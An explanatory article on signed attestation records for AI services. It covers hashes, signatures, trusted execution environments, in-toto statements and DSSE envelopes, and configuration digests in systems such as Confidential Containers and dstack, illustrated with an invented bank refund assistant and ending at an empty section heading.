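# Signed attestation documents for AI systems: DSSE envelopes, hardware attestation and hashed configuration records

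## What a signed record of an AI deployment contains

A signed attestation document, or signed record for short, identifies the software, settings, rules and model behind an AI service, and the protected hardware they run on, in a form that people outside the operating company can check. It contains short fingerprints of those items, a digital signature over the list of fingerprints, and a statement that the processor signs. Engineers developed these components for other purposes, such as securing web browsing and protecting rented cloud servers. By late 2026 several AI companies were selling or testing services that use them.

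Signed records are needed because most people use large models over a network, on somebody else's computers. A provider says which model and safeguards its service uses, and perhaps that it keeps no copy of the conversation. The customer sees only the replies, which might show no trace of a cheaper model, a loosened filter or a program that copies prompts to disk. The company serving a model is often not the one that trained it, so even an honest developer may be unable to vouch for what the customer gets. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the time of use, lists a deployer who lies about the model's identity among the threats these mechanisms must withstand.

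### Digests, signatures and protected hardware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and a small change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. By brute force, building a second file to match a given file's digest should take around 2^256 attempts, and finding any two files that share a digest should take around 2^128. A 64-character string can therefore identify the exact bytes of a model file of several hundred gigabytes, but it does not describe what those bytes do.

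A digital signature uses two keys, a private key *sk* that the signer keeps secret and a matching public key *pk* that the signer publishes. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*. Anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which should succeed only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. A valid signature ties a record to a key and shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. It does not show that the contents are true, because a provider can also sign a false list of digests.

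Someone checking a signature also needs to know whose key produced it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name or device. The certificate's issuer may need a certificate of its own, and so on up a chain that ends at a trust anchor, which is a key the checker has already decided to trust and has stored. Web browsers use such chains to check a site's identity. In hardware attestation, the trust anchor usually belongs to the processor's manufacturer.

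The remaining component is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that encryption has long protected data on disk and on the network, but a prompt is ordinarily unencrypted in memory while a model processes it, so the host's operating system and anyone with privileged access can reach it. A TEE encrypts that memory and blocks the host's software from accessing it. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), on which large models mostly run, have their own confidential mode.

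An outsider cannot see whether the TEE is there, so isolation alone would not help them. The hardware therefore also takes a measurement, which is a digest of the software or configuration it loads, and signs a report of its measurements, called a quote, with a key traceable to the chip maker. A provider can write anything elsewhere in a signed record, but it cannot forge the quote without breaking the hardware.

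### An invented example: the bank's refund assistant

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant that answers questions about accounts and may issue refunds of up to 500 without human approval. A supplier runs the assistant on rented cloud machines. The supplier has told the bank which model it uses and has agreed to the refund limit, but the bank wants stronger evidence than the supplier's word.

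The supplier's signed record has five entries, all covered by the signature. The image digest identifies the container image, a package holding the program and libraries that receive customers' messages, call the model and pass refund orders to the payment system. The configuration digest identifies the program's startup settings, such as the address of the payment system and whether the program saves conversations. The policy digest identifies the behaviour policy, the rules about what the AI may do: the instructions placed ahead of every conversation, the filter settings, the list of tools the assistant can use, and the figure of 500. The weights digest identifies the files of numbers that make up the trained model. The last entry refers to a quote from the TEE that, according to the supplier, is running all of this.

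If the supplier raises the limit to 5,000, the policy file changes, and so does an honestly computed digest of it. A bank that holds the earlier record can see that something changed, but it needs the file to find out what.

Digests also let a company commit to a document without publishing it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model. The agency wants to hide its scoring rubric because applicants who knew it would tailor their proposals to it, but a rejected applicant wants assurance that the agency used the rubric it had declared. Bicakci proposes a signed, timestamped bundle for each proposal. The bundle links hashes of the original submission and the cleaned-up text that the model reads, a measurement of the model and rubric, and the resulting evaluation. An auditor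 or appeal board can then check on the applicant's behalf that the rubric used matches the one declared, while the rubric stays confidential.

According to Bicakci, a match is evidence that the declared model and rubric processed the unmodified submission, but it does not establish whether the score was fair or scientifically sound. For the bank, a correct record would likewise support the supplier's account of which policy file it had loaded. Deciding whether a particular customer deserved a refund of 480 would require a different kind of review.

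### Who vouches for the entries

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the standard vocabulary for checks of this kind. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols. It describes roles and messages but does not prescribe a file format.

In its terms, the supplier's server is the *attester*, the machine whose state is in doubt. It produces *evidence*, a set of claims about itself that includes the quote. The chip maker is the *endorser*. It vouches that machines of this kind can reliably measure software and sign the results, typically through a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the hardware. A *reference-value provider* supplies the measurements a sound machine should report. For the bank's assistant, this could be the supplier, or an auditor who has built the program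 from its source code and computed the digests independently. The *verifier* checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values, then accepts or rejects it under its own appraisal policy. The bank is the *relying party*, which acts on the outcome, for instance by denying the assistant access to the payment system.

Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold practically any combination of roles. The bank can run the verifier on its own premises, or the supplier can run it and also provide the reference values. In the second case every role is filled, but the bank still relies largely on the supplier. Filling every role doesn't guarantee independence, so anyone judging a claim of attestation has to check who fills each one.

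The *attestation result* is the verifier's judgement on the measurements in the attester's evidence. The result and the evidence are easy to confuse because they may both be signed files about the same machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways a result reaches the relying party. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a result and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, as an employer might ask a university to confirm an applicant's degree.

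If the supplier presents only an attestation result, the bank learns that some verifier accepted the evidence. The bank then depends on that verifier's key, competence and appraisal policy, and it cannot appraise the machine again under stricter rules. If the bank receives the evidence, it can choose a verifier it trusts or appraise the evidence itself.

A record needs a quote because the supplier's software computes the policy and weights digests, and dishonest software could report false ones. Birkholz and colleagues note that claims in a layered system are not normally self-asserted, because each layer measures the next before starting it. In their example, code fixed in a chip measures the bootloader, the small program that starts a computer, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, which could in turn measure an application. In the bank's case, the hardware measures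 the first software to load, and each layer then measures the next, up to the program that hashes the policy file. The policy digest is then as credible as the measured program that produced it. If any layer starts the next without measuring it, the bank has only the supplier's word for everything above that point.

### Contracts, logs, model cards and proofs

A signed record overlaps with contracts, logs and model cards. A contract sets out what the supplier has promised and what the bank can claim if the supplier breaks that promise, while a signed record is evidence about whether the supplier kept part of it. An ordinary log lists events, such as each refund, and the operator who writes it can usually edit it or leave things out. A model card is a developer's description of a model in general, including its intended uses and test results, whereas a weights digest refers to the copy that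 a service reports having loaded.

A zero-knowledge proof of computation comes closest in purpose. It proves mathematically that a stated model produced a stated output, and anyone can check it without rerunning the model, seeing its weights or trusting a chip maker. But in April 2026, Bicakci judged that such proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

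Cryptographic methods for keeping prompts private have had similar problems with speed. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models from TEEs, a system called THOR that computes directly on encrypted data generates about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-token reply would take 25 minutes. Commercial services have turned to TEEs instead and accepted that they must depend on the hardware.

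### Attested services in late 2026

Specialised providers were the most open about attested inference, which means running a trained model for customers inside a TEE and giving them evidence of it. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as companies that use TEEs as a selling point. According to its *Private Inference* page, Phala offers customers an attestation report for its gateway, a signed receipt, and a reference to the attested session with the provider that serves the model. The format is the same across providers, which include Tinfoil, Privatemode and Chutes. Miller estimates that TEE providers carried at most 0.5 per cent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many model providers. Phala and NEAR AI both had security incidents that became known in November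 2026.

Cohere, a Canadian model developer, launched an encrypted tier of its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Kerner reports that it pairs a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, and Cohere says that every inference returns an attestation report. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, holds Cohere's reference values, so Intel acts as verifier when a machine starts. Kerner could not establish whether verification happens once at start-up or on every request. Cohere planned to publish the source code of its serving software but had not done so at launch.

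The late-2025 LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already had private AI clouds in production. It cautions that users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and provides a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. This service comes closer to the bank's record than those of the other large companies.

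In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's related requests and passes OpenAI staff only a narrow signal, such as an alert's category and severity. The announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), describes encryption keys held by the customer but does not mention attestation. A companion product, Private Inference, does use attestation, and chief executive Sam Altman said on 25 November that it was in trials with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that it runs in "attested confidential environments", that OpenAI's product page lists it as an alpha, and that it has no date for general release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), adds that OpenAI had not announced a price. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali,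 the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, calls the field "an open area of exploration" and lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic had published an architecture for confidential inference that protects both the customer's data and the developer's weights and includes attestation of the running workload. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic had begun to require 30 days' retention of data from business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. By September, according to press reports that Kerner cites, Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in retention policy. That month Anthropic announced a different kind of protection for businesses. Under the scheme, 凤凰网 reports,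 data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, and alerts from automated monitoring go straight to the customer. These keys give the customer control over stored data but, unlike a quote, provide no evidence of which program handled a prompt while it was in memory.

Services therefore differ a good deal in what they let customers check. In the fullest arrangement Miller describes, the customer's software examines the attestation before it sends a prompt. Auditors compare the measured software with digests of publicly available source code, and public logs preserve both, so anyone can later work out what ran on a given day. Where the source code is closed, a customer can at most confirm that the machine matches the values the vendor registered. That check would reveal an unannounced substitution, but not a line in the approved software that saves every prompt.

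## How a DSSE envelope is signed and read

The bank's supplier must write its five entries out as bytes before signing them, and the bank's software must later recover exactly those bytes and interpret them the same way. An open format called an in-toto Statement structures the claims, and another, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), carries the statement and its signatures. Software developers created both formats to record who built a program and from what source code, and some AI companies have since adopted them.

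### The record as an in-toto Statement

in-toto is an open-source project within the Cloud Native Computing Foundation that publishes formats for verifiable claims about how people produce software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement is a JSON object, which is structured text made of named fields. The `subject` field lists the artefacts that the claims concern, each with its digest. The `predicate` field holds the claims, and `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, so that software knows which fields to expect. A fourth field, `_type`, gives the version of the statement format. The bank record could look like this:

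```
{
  "_type": "<identifier of the Statement v1 format>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "refund-assistant",
    "digest": {"sha256": "9c1e…"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:ai-deployment:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "configuration": {"sha256": "47b0…"},
    "policy":        {"sha256": "e25d…"},
    "weights":       {"sha256": "08fa…"},
    "quote":         {"sha256": "b36c…"}
  }
}
```

The example shortens the digests and uses an invented predicate type. A real type needs a written definition that both companies accept. That definition would specify, for example, whether `policy` covers the list of tools as well as the instructions to the model.

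The container image is the subject, and the record is a claim that the supplier runs this image with this configuration, policy and model on the machine that produced this quote. If all four files were subjects, the statement would apply to each separately, and a tool that matched the policy file could report success without checking the model.

in-toto matches subjects by digest and not by name. Where a subject has digests under several algorithms, one agreeing digest is enough, so supplier and bank have to settle which algorithms count. If the bank's software still accepted MD5, an old hash function for which anyone can construct two files with the same digest, the supplier could prepare two images in advance and later swap one for the other.

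### The bytes under the signature

Written without spaces or line breaks, with its digests and identifiers in full, the statement takes 586 bytes. The supplier places it in an envelope with the three fields that *DSSE Envelope* (2024) defines:

```
{
  "payload": "<the statement in base64>",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [{
    "keyid": "supplier-release-1",
    "sig": "<the signature in base64>"
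  }]
}
```

JSON cannot hold raw bytes, so the envelope uses base64, which represents bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 586 bytes become 784 characters. The `payloadType` field specifies how to interpret the payload, and `signatures` is a list because several parties may sign.

The signature does not cover the envelope's own text. Under *DSSE Protocol* (2024), signer and verifier each construct a separate string of bytes, the pre-authentication encoding (PAE), and the signature covers that:

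*s* = Sign(*sk*, PAE(*type*, *body*))

PAE(*type*, *body*) = `DSSEv1` ␣ len(*type*) ␣ *type* ␣ len(*body*) ␣ *body*

Here *body* is the statement before base64, ␣ is a single space, and len gives a length in bytes as an ordinary decimal number. The type for in-toto statements is 28 bytes long, so the supplier signs a string that begins:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 586 {"_type":
```

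The whole string is 629 bytes, of which the first 43 are the prefix.

The lengths show where each part ends. If the signer joined the type and the body directly, the pairs ("ab", "c") and ("a", "bc") would both give `abc`, and a signature on one pair would be valid for the other. Adding a space between the parts would not prevent this, because ("a b", "c") and ("a", "b c") both give `a b c`. Under PAE, the first two pairs become `DSSEv1 2 ab 1 c` and `DSSEv1 1 a 2 bc`. Each length comes before its part, so a program reading from the left can split the string in only one way, and two different pairs can never produce the same string.

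An early version of DSSE wrote the lengths as binary numbers. *Use a simpler PAE* (MarkLodato, 2021) proposed decimal digits instead, after the apparent complexity had put off a potential user. In the same discussion, MarkLodato explained that base64 stays out of the signed bytes because it belongs to the JSON packaging, and anyone should be able to repackage an envelope in another encoding without invalidating the signature.

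### Why the type is part of the message

The same bytes can be valid in more than one format. *Is that ASCII or is it Protobuf?* (Varda, 2015) contains a line of text that reads as a login challenge from a website. The same line decodes as a cheque for $100 in Protocol Buffers, a binary format from Google. A user who signs the challenge to log in has also signed the cheque.

Varda built that example by hand, but an established standard has a similar weakness. IETF's *EUF-CMA for CMS SignedData* (2025) describes an attack on CMS, a format for signed messages. CMS lets a signer sign either a message directly or a list of attributes that includes the message's hash. An attacker persuades someone to sign a message that is also a valid attribute list containing the hash of a second message. The attacker then attaches that list to the second message, and the original signature still verifies. According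 to the draft, only a small fraction of systems are vulnerable, because the attacker has limited freedom in choosing the messages.

In the bank's case, suppose the supplier's engineers sign both proposed and approved policies, and a file of either kind may contain `{"refundLimit":5000}`. Without a signed type, anyone could present a signed proposal as an approved policy. If the two kinds of file have different DSSE types, their PAE strings differ, and the signature fails verification under the wrong type. This works only if the types are specific. *DSSE Protocol* advises against `application/json`, which identifies the encoding but not the meaning. Even `application/vnd.in-toto+json` is broad, since all in-toto statements share it, but each statement also contains a narrower `predicateType`, which the signature covers.

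A small programming error can undo this protection. According to OSV's *GHSA-jfc7-64v2-mr8c* (2026), a security advisory from June, a JavaScript library for the signing service Sigstore kept only the low byte of each character when it built the PAE. This turned "t" and "Ŵ" into the same byte, so an attacker could replace every letter of the type without invalidating the signature. Version 3.2.1 fixed the error. A verifier that accepted only exact labels from a fixed list would have rejected the altered type, but software that used a default reading for unrecognized types would have been exposed.

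The opening `DSSEv1` distinguishes DSSE signatures from others made with the same key, but only if other programs using that key don't sign messages with the same opening. If the supplier also used its key in a login system that signs any challenge it receives, an attacker could submit the PAE of a forged record as the challenge and get a valid signature for the record. Varda's preferred remedy is a different key for each purpose.

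### Signing bytes instead of JSON objects

The same JSON data can be written in different ways, such as `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{"b":2,"a":1}`, which have different digests. This is a problem for formats that put a signature inside the object it protects, because the verifier has to remove the signature and write out the remaining fields as the signer's exact bytes. Both sides therefore need canonicalisation, a set of rules that gives each object a single written form, including the order of fields and the format of numbers. They must implement the rules identically, and the verifier has to apply them to data it has not yet authenticated.

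in-toto's earlier signature wrapper worked this way. A description of a student project to replace it, Google Summer of Code's *in-toto*, gives security as the reason for moving to DSSE. In March 2023, after the firm X41 audited the source code, in-toto developers recorded a related problem: differences between JSON parsers could make one signature verify for different payloads.

Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) recommends a simpler method for cases where both sides share a secret key. The sender turns the object into bytes in any way, authenticates those bytes and sends them. DSSE does the same with digital signatures. The supplier may put the fields in any order because the bank never has to recreate that order. The drawbacks are that people cannot read the payload without decoding it, and adding even one space to the statement invalidates the signature. Canonical JSON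 remains useful for computing the configuration digest when the settings are not stored in a single file.

### Checking before reading

The bank's software decodes the envelope, rebuilds the PAE from the type and body it received, and checks the signature against a public key that the bank already trusts. If the signature is valid, the software confirms that it supports the payload type and then parses the statement. This order prevents a statement without a trusted signature from reaching the code that interprets statements. The software must parse the outer envelope before it can check the signature, but the envelope has only a few simple fields.

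Both DSSE specifications forbid a program from rereading the payload from the envelope after the signature check. The checking code should instead pass the bytes it verified to the application. Suppose an attacker sends an envelope with two `payload` fields, one genuine and one forged. Some JSON libraries keep the first duplicate and others keep the last. If the checking code reads the genuine payload and the application then parses the envelope again with a library that keeps the other field, the application acts on the forgery even though the signature check passed.

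The `keyid` field needs similar caution because the signature does not cover it. It is a hint about which key to try, and *DSSE Protocol* bars its use in security decisions. An attacker could change `junior-engineer` to `head-of-risk` and the signature would still verify. Software that used the label to identify who approved a record would then credit the wrong person, so it should instead use the name the bank has on file for the key that verified the signature.

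All signatures in an envelope cover the same PAE. The bank can require valid signatures from at least *t* of *n* trusted keys, for instance two of three keys held by the supplier, the bank's security team and an outside auditor. Its software must count distinct keys rather than signatures, because one key can often produce many valid signatures on the same bytes. A threshold also treats the keys as interchangeable, so a supplier that controlled two of the three could meet it alone. The project's Go library, *package dsse*, returns the keys it accepted, so an application can check that the auditor's key is among them. A reader cannot tell whether someone has removed a signature, because an envelope with two signatures is equivalent to two envelopes with one each.

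The software must also compare the statement's subject with the file it is verifying. The security company Corgea describes a 2026 flaw in Sigstore's Ruby library, which made this comparison and then ignored the result. This was the only one of twelve checks whose failure had no effect, so anyone with a valid attestation for program A could present it as an attestation for program B.

### JWS and COSE

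Two other standards, JSON Web Signature (JWS) and COSE, do much the same job as DSSE. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a compact form made up of a header, a payload and a signature, in that order, each encoded in a variant of base64 and separated by dots. The signer signs the encoded header and payload, including the dot between them, so JWS also avoids canonicalisation. Its header can include an optional type.

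The main difference is what else the JWS header contains. It must specify the signing algorithm, in a field called `alg`, and it may supply the public key or an address from which to fetch one. A verifier has to parse this header before it has authenticated anything, and Latacora objects to JSON Web Tokens, which commonly use JWS, for this reason. Jones and colleagues also define an `alg` value of `none` for messages with no protection at all. A verifier that simply follows the header could accept a forged record marked `none`, or check a forgery against the forger's own key. If the verifier is configured beforehand to accept only specific algorithms, keys and types, JWS can give the same assurance as DSSE. The DSSE envelope has no algorithm field, which removes one opportunity for error but means the two companies must agree on an algorithm by other means.

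COSE is a relative of JWS built on CBOR, a compact binary counterpart to JSON. Amazon's cloud uses COSE_Sign1, the single-signature form of COSE, for the quotes of its Nitro Enclaves. Like JWS, IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* distinguishes protected headers, which the signature covers, from unprotected ones, which anyone can alter. Authlete's *Class SigStructure* reproduces the standard's definition, under which the signer of a COSE_Sign1 message signs a list containing the label `Signature1`, the protected headers, any outside data that both parties already hold, and the payload. The label has the same function as `DSSEv1`, and CBOR marks the length of each item. DSSE has no slot for outside data, so an application must put such data in the payload for the signature to cover it.

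If the supplier rented machines from Amazon, the bank would need software for both DSSE and COSE. Converting a quote from COSE to DSSE would invalidate Amazon's signature, because the two formats sign different bytes. The supplier would have to keep the quote unchanged and either enclose it in the record or refer to it by digest.

### Whose key signed the record

A valid envelope proves that a holder of a particular private key signed these bytes and their declared type, but it doesn't prove that the claims are true. How much the bank should trust the claims depends on who controls the key and what the signer could know.

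The supplier's release engineer could sign with a long-lived key. The bank would store the public key once and could then check records offline for years. The signature commits a known team to the claims, which may help in a dispute. But a thief who copies the private key can sign in the team's name, and an engineer who signs before deployment cannot vouch for what the machines later load.

A build service can sign instead, using Sigstore to avoid keeping a permanent key. GitHub's *actions/attest*, for example, signs in-toto statements this way. GitHub gives the build job a token that identifies its repository and workflow (the script that controls the build). The job creates a new key pair, and Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow and is valid for a few minutes. The job signs the statement and discards the private key. A public log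 preserves evidence that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

Under this arrangement the bank trusts a named workflow, so its software has to check the name. Sigstore also issues certificates to strangers' workflows, so a valid certificate alone shows only that somebody's workflow signed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48815* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a failure in this kind of check. Sigstore's JavaScript package let developers specify details that a signer's certificate must contain, but versions before 4.1.1 discarded those requirements without checking them. Short-lived keys are of little use to a thief, but the bank now also relies on GitHub and Sigstore, and anyone who can change the workflow can change what it signs.

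Software inside a TEE can observe the running machine, which neither the engineer nor the build service does. It creates a key when it starts, keeps the private half in protected memory and signs digests of the files it has just loaded. If the key is only in memory, a restart destroys it and the bank has to accept a new one. The bank also needs a quote showing that the key belongs to the measured software, because the signature alone looks the same as one made on an ordinary laptop.

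### Tinfoil's build attestation

Tinfoil serves open models from TEEs, and its *Attestation Architecture* describes how a build service signs the measurements that its machines should report. A configuration file in a public GitHub repository lists the container images, a cryptographic commitment to the model weights, and the virtual machine's version and resources. When Tinfoil tags a release, a GitHub workflow builds the machine's image, calculates the expected measurements and signs them under its Sigstore identity. The signed bundle then goes into Sigstore's public log.

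In an older Tinfoil demonstration for AWS Nitro, the user downloads an image, computes its digest and fetches the attestation for that digest. A command-line tool then checks the signature, requiring that GitHub issued the signer's identity and that the signer is the project's release workflow. Finally, the user extracts the DSSE payload, decodes the base64 and reads the measurements from the predicate.

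The demonstration would need two changes for automated use. Its pattern for the workflow's name leaves the ending open, so a run of the same workflow from any branch would pass. Its last step reopens the file with a different program from the one that checked it, which the DSSE specifications forbid.

Tinfoil defines a predicate for machines with either AMD or Intel processors. It contains three values: the launch measurement that SEV-SNP reports, and two registers that TDX fills as the machine starts. GitHub can sign these reference values before any machine has run the release, so the envelope doesn't show that any machine is running it now. Tinfoil's client software therefore gets a quote from the live machine and compares its measurements with those in the envelope before sending a prompt.

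Tinfoil also acknowledges in its technical overview that the log proves which binary GitHub built, but not that the binary matches the published source code. An auditor can check whether they match by rebuilding the image, because Tinfoil designed the build to produce identical bytes each time. The customer also has to decide which signed releases to accept. In a feature still in beta in November 2026, a customer who specifies only a repository accepts any of its releases that has valid provenance and a recent freshness check, even if a newer release exists. A customer who also specifies a digest accepts only the release with that digest.

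## What the hashes of images, configurations, policies and model weights establish

If a digest equals its reference value, the hashed file is identical to the reference file. How much this establishes depends on which bytes the supplier hashed, which program computed the digest, and what that program did with the bytes afterwards. These differ among the image, configuration, policy and weights digests in the bank's record.

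### Container images

The supplier could refer to its image as `refund-assistant:2.1`. Here `2.1` is a tag, which a registry (a server that stores images) maps to an image. Anyone who controls the supplier's account on the registry can point the tag at a different image, so a tag is poor evidence of what ran. The form `refund-assistant@sha256:9c1e…` identifies the image by a hash of its content. Software that downloads the image can hash what it receives and reject it if the hashes don't match.

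The image digest is the SHA-256 of a JSON document called the manifest, which lists the digests of the image's parts. These parts are the layers, which are stacked, compressed archives of files, and a small settings file with the default start-up command and environment variables. If a developer edits one line of the program, the digest of the layer containing it changes, and so do the manifest and the image digest. The supplier's build tool computes these values, and anyone with a copy of the image can recompute them. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, includes the manifest digest of every running image in the evidence that a verifier should compare with an approved list.

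Some mismatches are harmless. Compressing the same files again with different settings changes the digest, even though the files unpack identically. An image built for several types of processor also has an index, with its own digest, that lists the manifests, so the supplier and the bank have to agree on which digest to use.

The check must also happen where the operator cannot interfere. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each group of containers in its own TEE virtual machine. In Red Hat's version (2026), the protected machine downloads the image itself and can check the publisher's signature before starting it. A signature check alone is looser than a digest check because it accepts every image the publisher has signed with that key, including old versions with known flaws.

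Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service, instead lets the untrusted host download the images, and the protected machine checks each layer when attaching it. According to *Confidential Container Groups*, a 2024 article on the design, the check uses a Linux feature called dm-verity, which divides a layer into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in groups until a single root hash remains. The protected machine compares this root hash with an approved value. It also checks each block against the tree of hashes whenever a program reads that block, so if the host later alters the layer, reading the altered data causes an error.

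An unchanged image can still behave differently from one machine to the next. The attacker in *Confidential Container Groups* controls the host and can alter the start-up command, the environment variables, the order of the layers and the directories mounted in a container. In the refund assistant, a different start-up command could run a debugging tool from the same image instead of the main program. A changed environment variable could send refund orders to another address. If the host mounted its own directory over the policy file, the program would read the host's version instead of the original.

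After it starts, a program may also download code that was not in any image layer. Spina and colleagues consider this a particular problem for AI services, because developers often write them in languages such as Python, whose programs can load or generate code while running. The TEE does not prevent such downloads. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that running software in a confidential virtual machine does not in itself restrict its network traffic or disk writes. A matching image digest therefore establishes which files the container started from, but not how the operator started it or what it fetched later.

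### Configurations and canonical JSON

Settings reach a program from files, the command line, environment variables and defaults in the code. If the supplier's deployment tool hashes only the file, an environment variable that overrides one of its lines leaves the digest unchanged. Measured code inside the TEE can do better by collecting the settings in force after start-up and hashing those. It then has to write them out as bytes, and JSON again allows more than one form:

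```
{"saveChats": false, "refund": {"currency": "EUR", "alertAt": 4.0e2}}
{"refund":{"alertAt":400,"currency":"EUR"},"saveChats":false}
```

The lines differ only in spacing, field order and how they write 400, but their hashes are different, so a bank that hashed the second would reject an honest supplier that hashed the first.

RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), removes these differences. It drops the spaces between elements, sorts the fields of every object, including nested ones, and fixes how to escape special characters. It writes numbers as JavaScript does and encodes the result in UTF-8. Both lines above become the second one, so the two companies get the same digest whatever programming languages they use.

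Phala has its customers apply JCS to its gateway's list of public keys before hashing it, and warns that sorting the fields with jq, a common command-line tool, is not a general substitute. Sorting does not determine how numbers are written, for example. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) has sample code for a different file that sorts only the outermost fields, so reordering the fields of a nested object would change the digest. For one step, the tutorial's text specifies the hash function Keccak-256, but its code calls SHA3-256, a closely related function that gives different output. Customers who followed the text would therefore compute a different reference value for the same application than those who followed the code.

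JCS makes the notation uniform, but configurations that have the same effect can still have different digests. It keeps lists in their original order, even where order makes no difference, and it treats a missing field as different from a field set to its default value. JSON software commonly stores numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format that cannot represent every whole number above 2^53. Such software reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so configurations with two different account numbers could have the same digest. Writing long identifiers as text avoids this.

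### Putting the configuration in the quote

Because dishonest software could report a false configuration digest, several systems also place one in the hardware quote.

In Confidential Containers, the start-up configuration is called Init-Data. Red Hat says it can include the address of the attestation service, rules about which images the machine may run, and an execution policy. The *Initdata Specification* defines it as a document with a version number, the name of a hash algorithm and a set of named text entries. The user prepares the document, and the host writes its digest into a field of the quote when it starts the machine. This field is the 32-byte HOSTDATA on AMD SEV-SNP and the 48-byte MRCONFIGID on Intel TDX.

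An untrusted host fills in the field. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, part of the documentation for a confidential-container product called Contrast, notes that the value is opaque to AMD's security processor, which includes it in the quote. Two comparisons detect tampering by the host. Software inside the machine hashes the document it received and compares the result with the field, and the outside verifier compares the field with a reference value. If the host delivers an altered document but keeps the original digest, the inside comparison fails. If the host changes both, the verifier finds an unexpected digest. The quote must also cover the software that makes the inside comparison, because a modified version could skip it.

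The digest covers the Init-Data document as written, so the same entries in JSON and in TOML, another text format for settings, have different digests. A SHA-384 digest fills Intel's 48-byte field, but the specification cuts off its last 16 bytes to fit AMD's 32-byte field. A SHA-256 digest fits AMD's field and is padded with 16 zero bytes to fill Intel's. The verifier has to compute its reference value in the same way. An entry in Red Hat's issue tracker reports that Init-Data checks failed for people following instructions that mixed SHA-384 with SHA-256. The host can read Init-Data, so it should not contain passwords or keys. The machine has to fetch those after it passes attestation.

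Azure Container Instances uses the same AMD field for the digest of an execution policy. Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* explains that the host supplies the policy's SHA-256 digest as the machine boots and the policy stays fixed for the machine's lifetime. The policy lists the permitted layers, commands, environment variables and mounts, so its digest covers much of what an image digest does not.

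dstack, the open-source software that Phala uses to run containers in TDX machines, hashes a file called `app-compose.json`. The file names the container images and their settings. Its SHA-256 digest, the compose hash, contributes to MRCONFIGID, either directly or through a further hash that also covers the application's identifier and key service. dstack also adds the compose hash to RTMR3, a register that software can extend but not overwrite. zkSecurity, which audited dstack, confirms that this happens before the machine has its keys for stored data and encrypted connections. An operator therefore can't obtain the keys first and choose the application afterwards. Phala recommends MRCONFIGID for routine checks, because RTMR3 also includes a value from the key service that can change at each start. To find the compose hash there, a customer has to replay a log of ten events.

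| System | Bytes under the digest | Place in the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Containers | Whole Init-Data document, in its original encoding | HOSTDATA (AMD) or MRCONFIGID (Intel) |
| Azure Container Instances | Execution policy | HOSTDATA (AMD) |
| dstack | `app-compose.json` | MRCONFIGID and RTMR3 (Intel) |

A matching compose hash does not always establish which images ran or which settings they used. If `app-compose.json` names an image by its tag, the registry can serve a new image under that tag while the file and its hash stay the same. Phala's *Verify Your Application* therefore advises customers to check that every image in the file has a SHA-256 digest. The file also lists the names of environment variables that the operator may set, such as `API_KEY`, but in Phala's example it does not contain their values. If the refund limit came from such a variable, the supplier could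 raise it from 500 to 5,000 without changing the compose hash.

Phala also publishes a "security proof" that an application that passes its full list of checks runs with "no security gaps". It argues that any tampering would change a measurement and cause a check to fail. This addresses unauthorised changes, but the approved software could itself have a flaw, and its measurements would still match.

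### Identifying a policy and enforcing it

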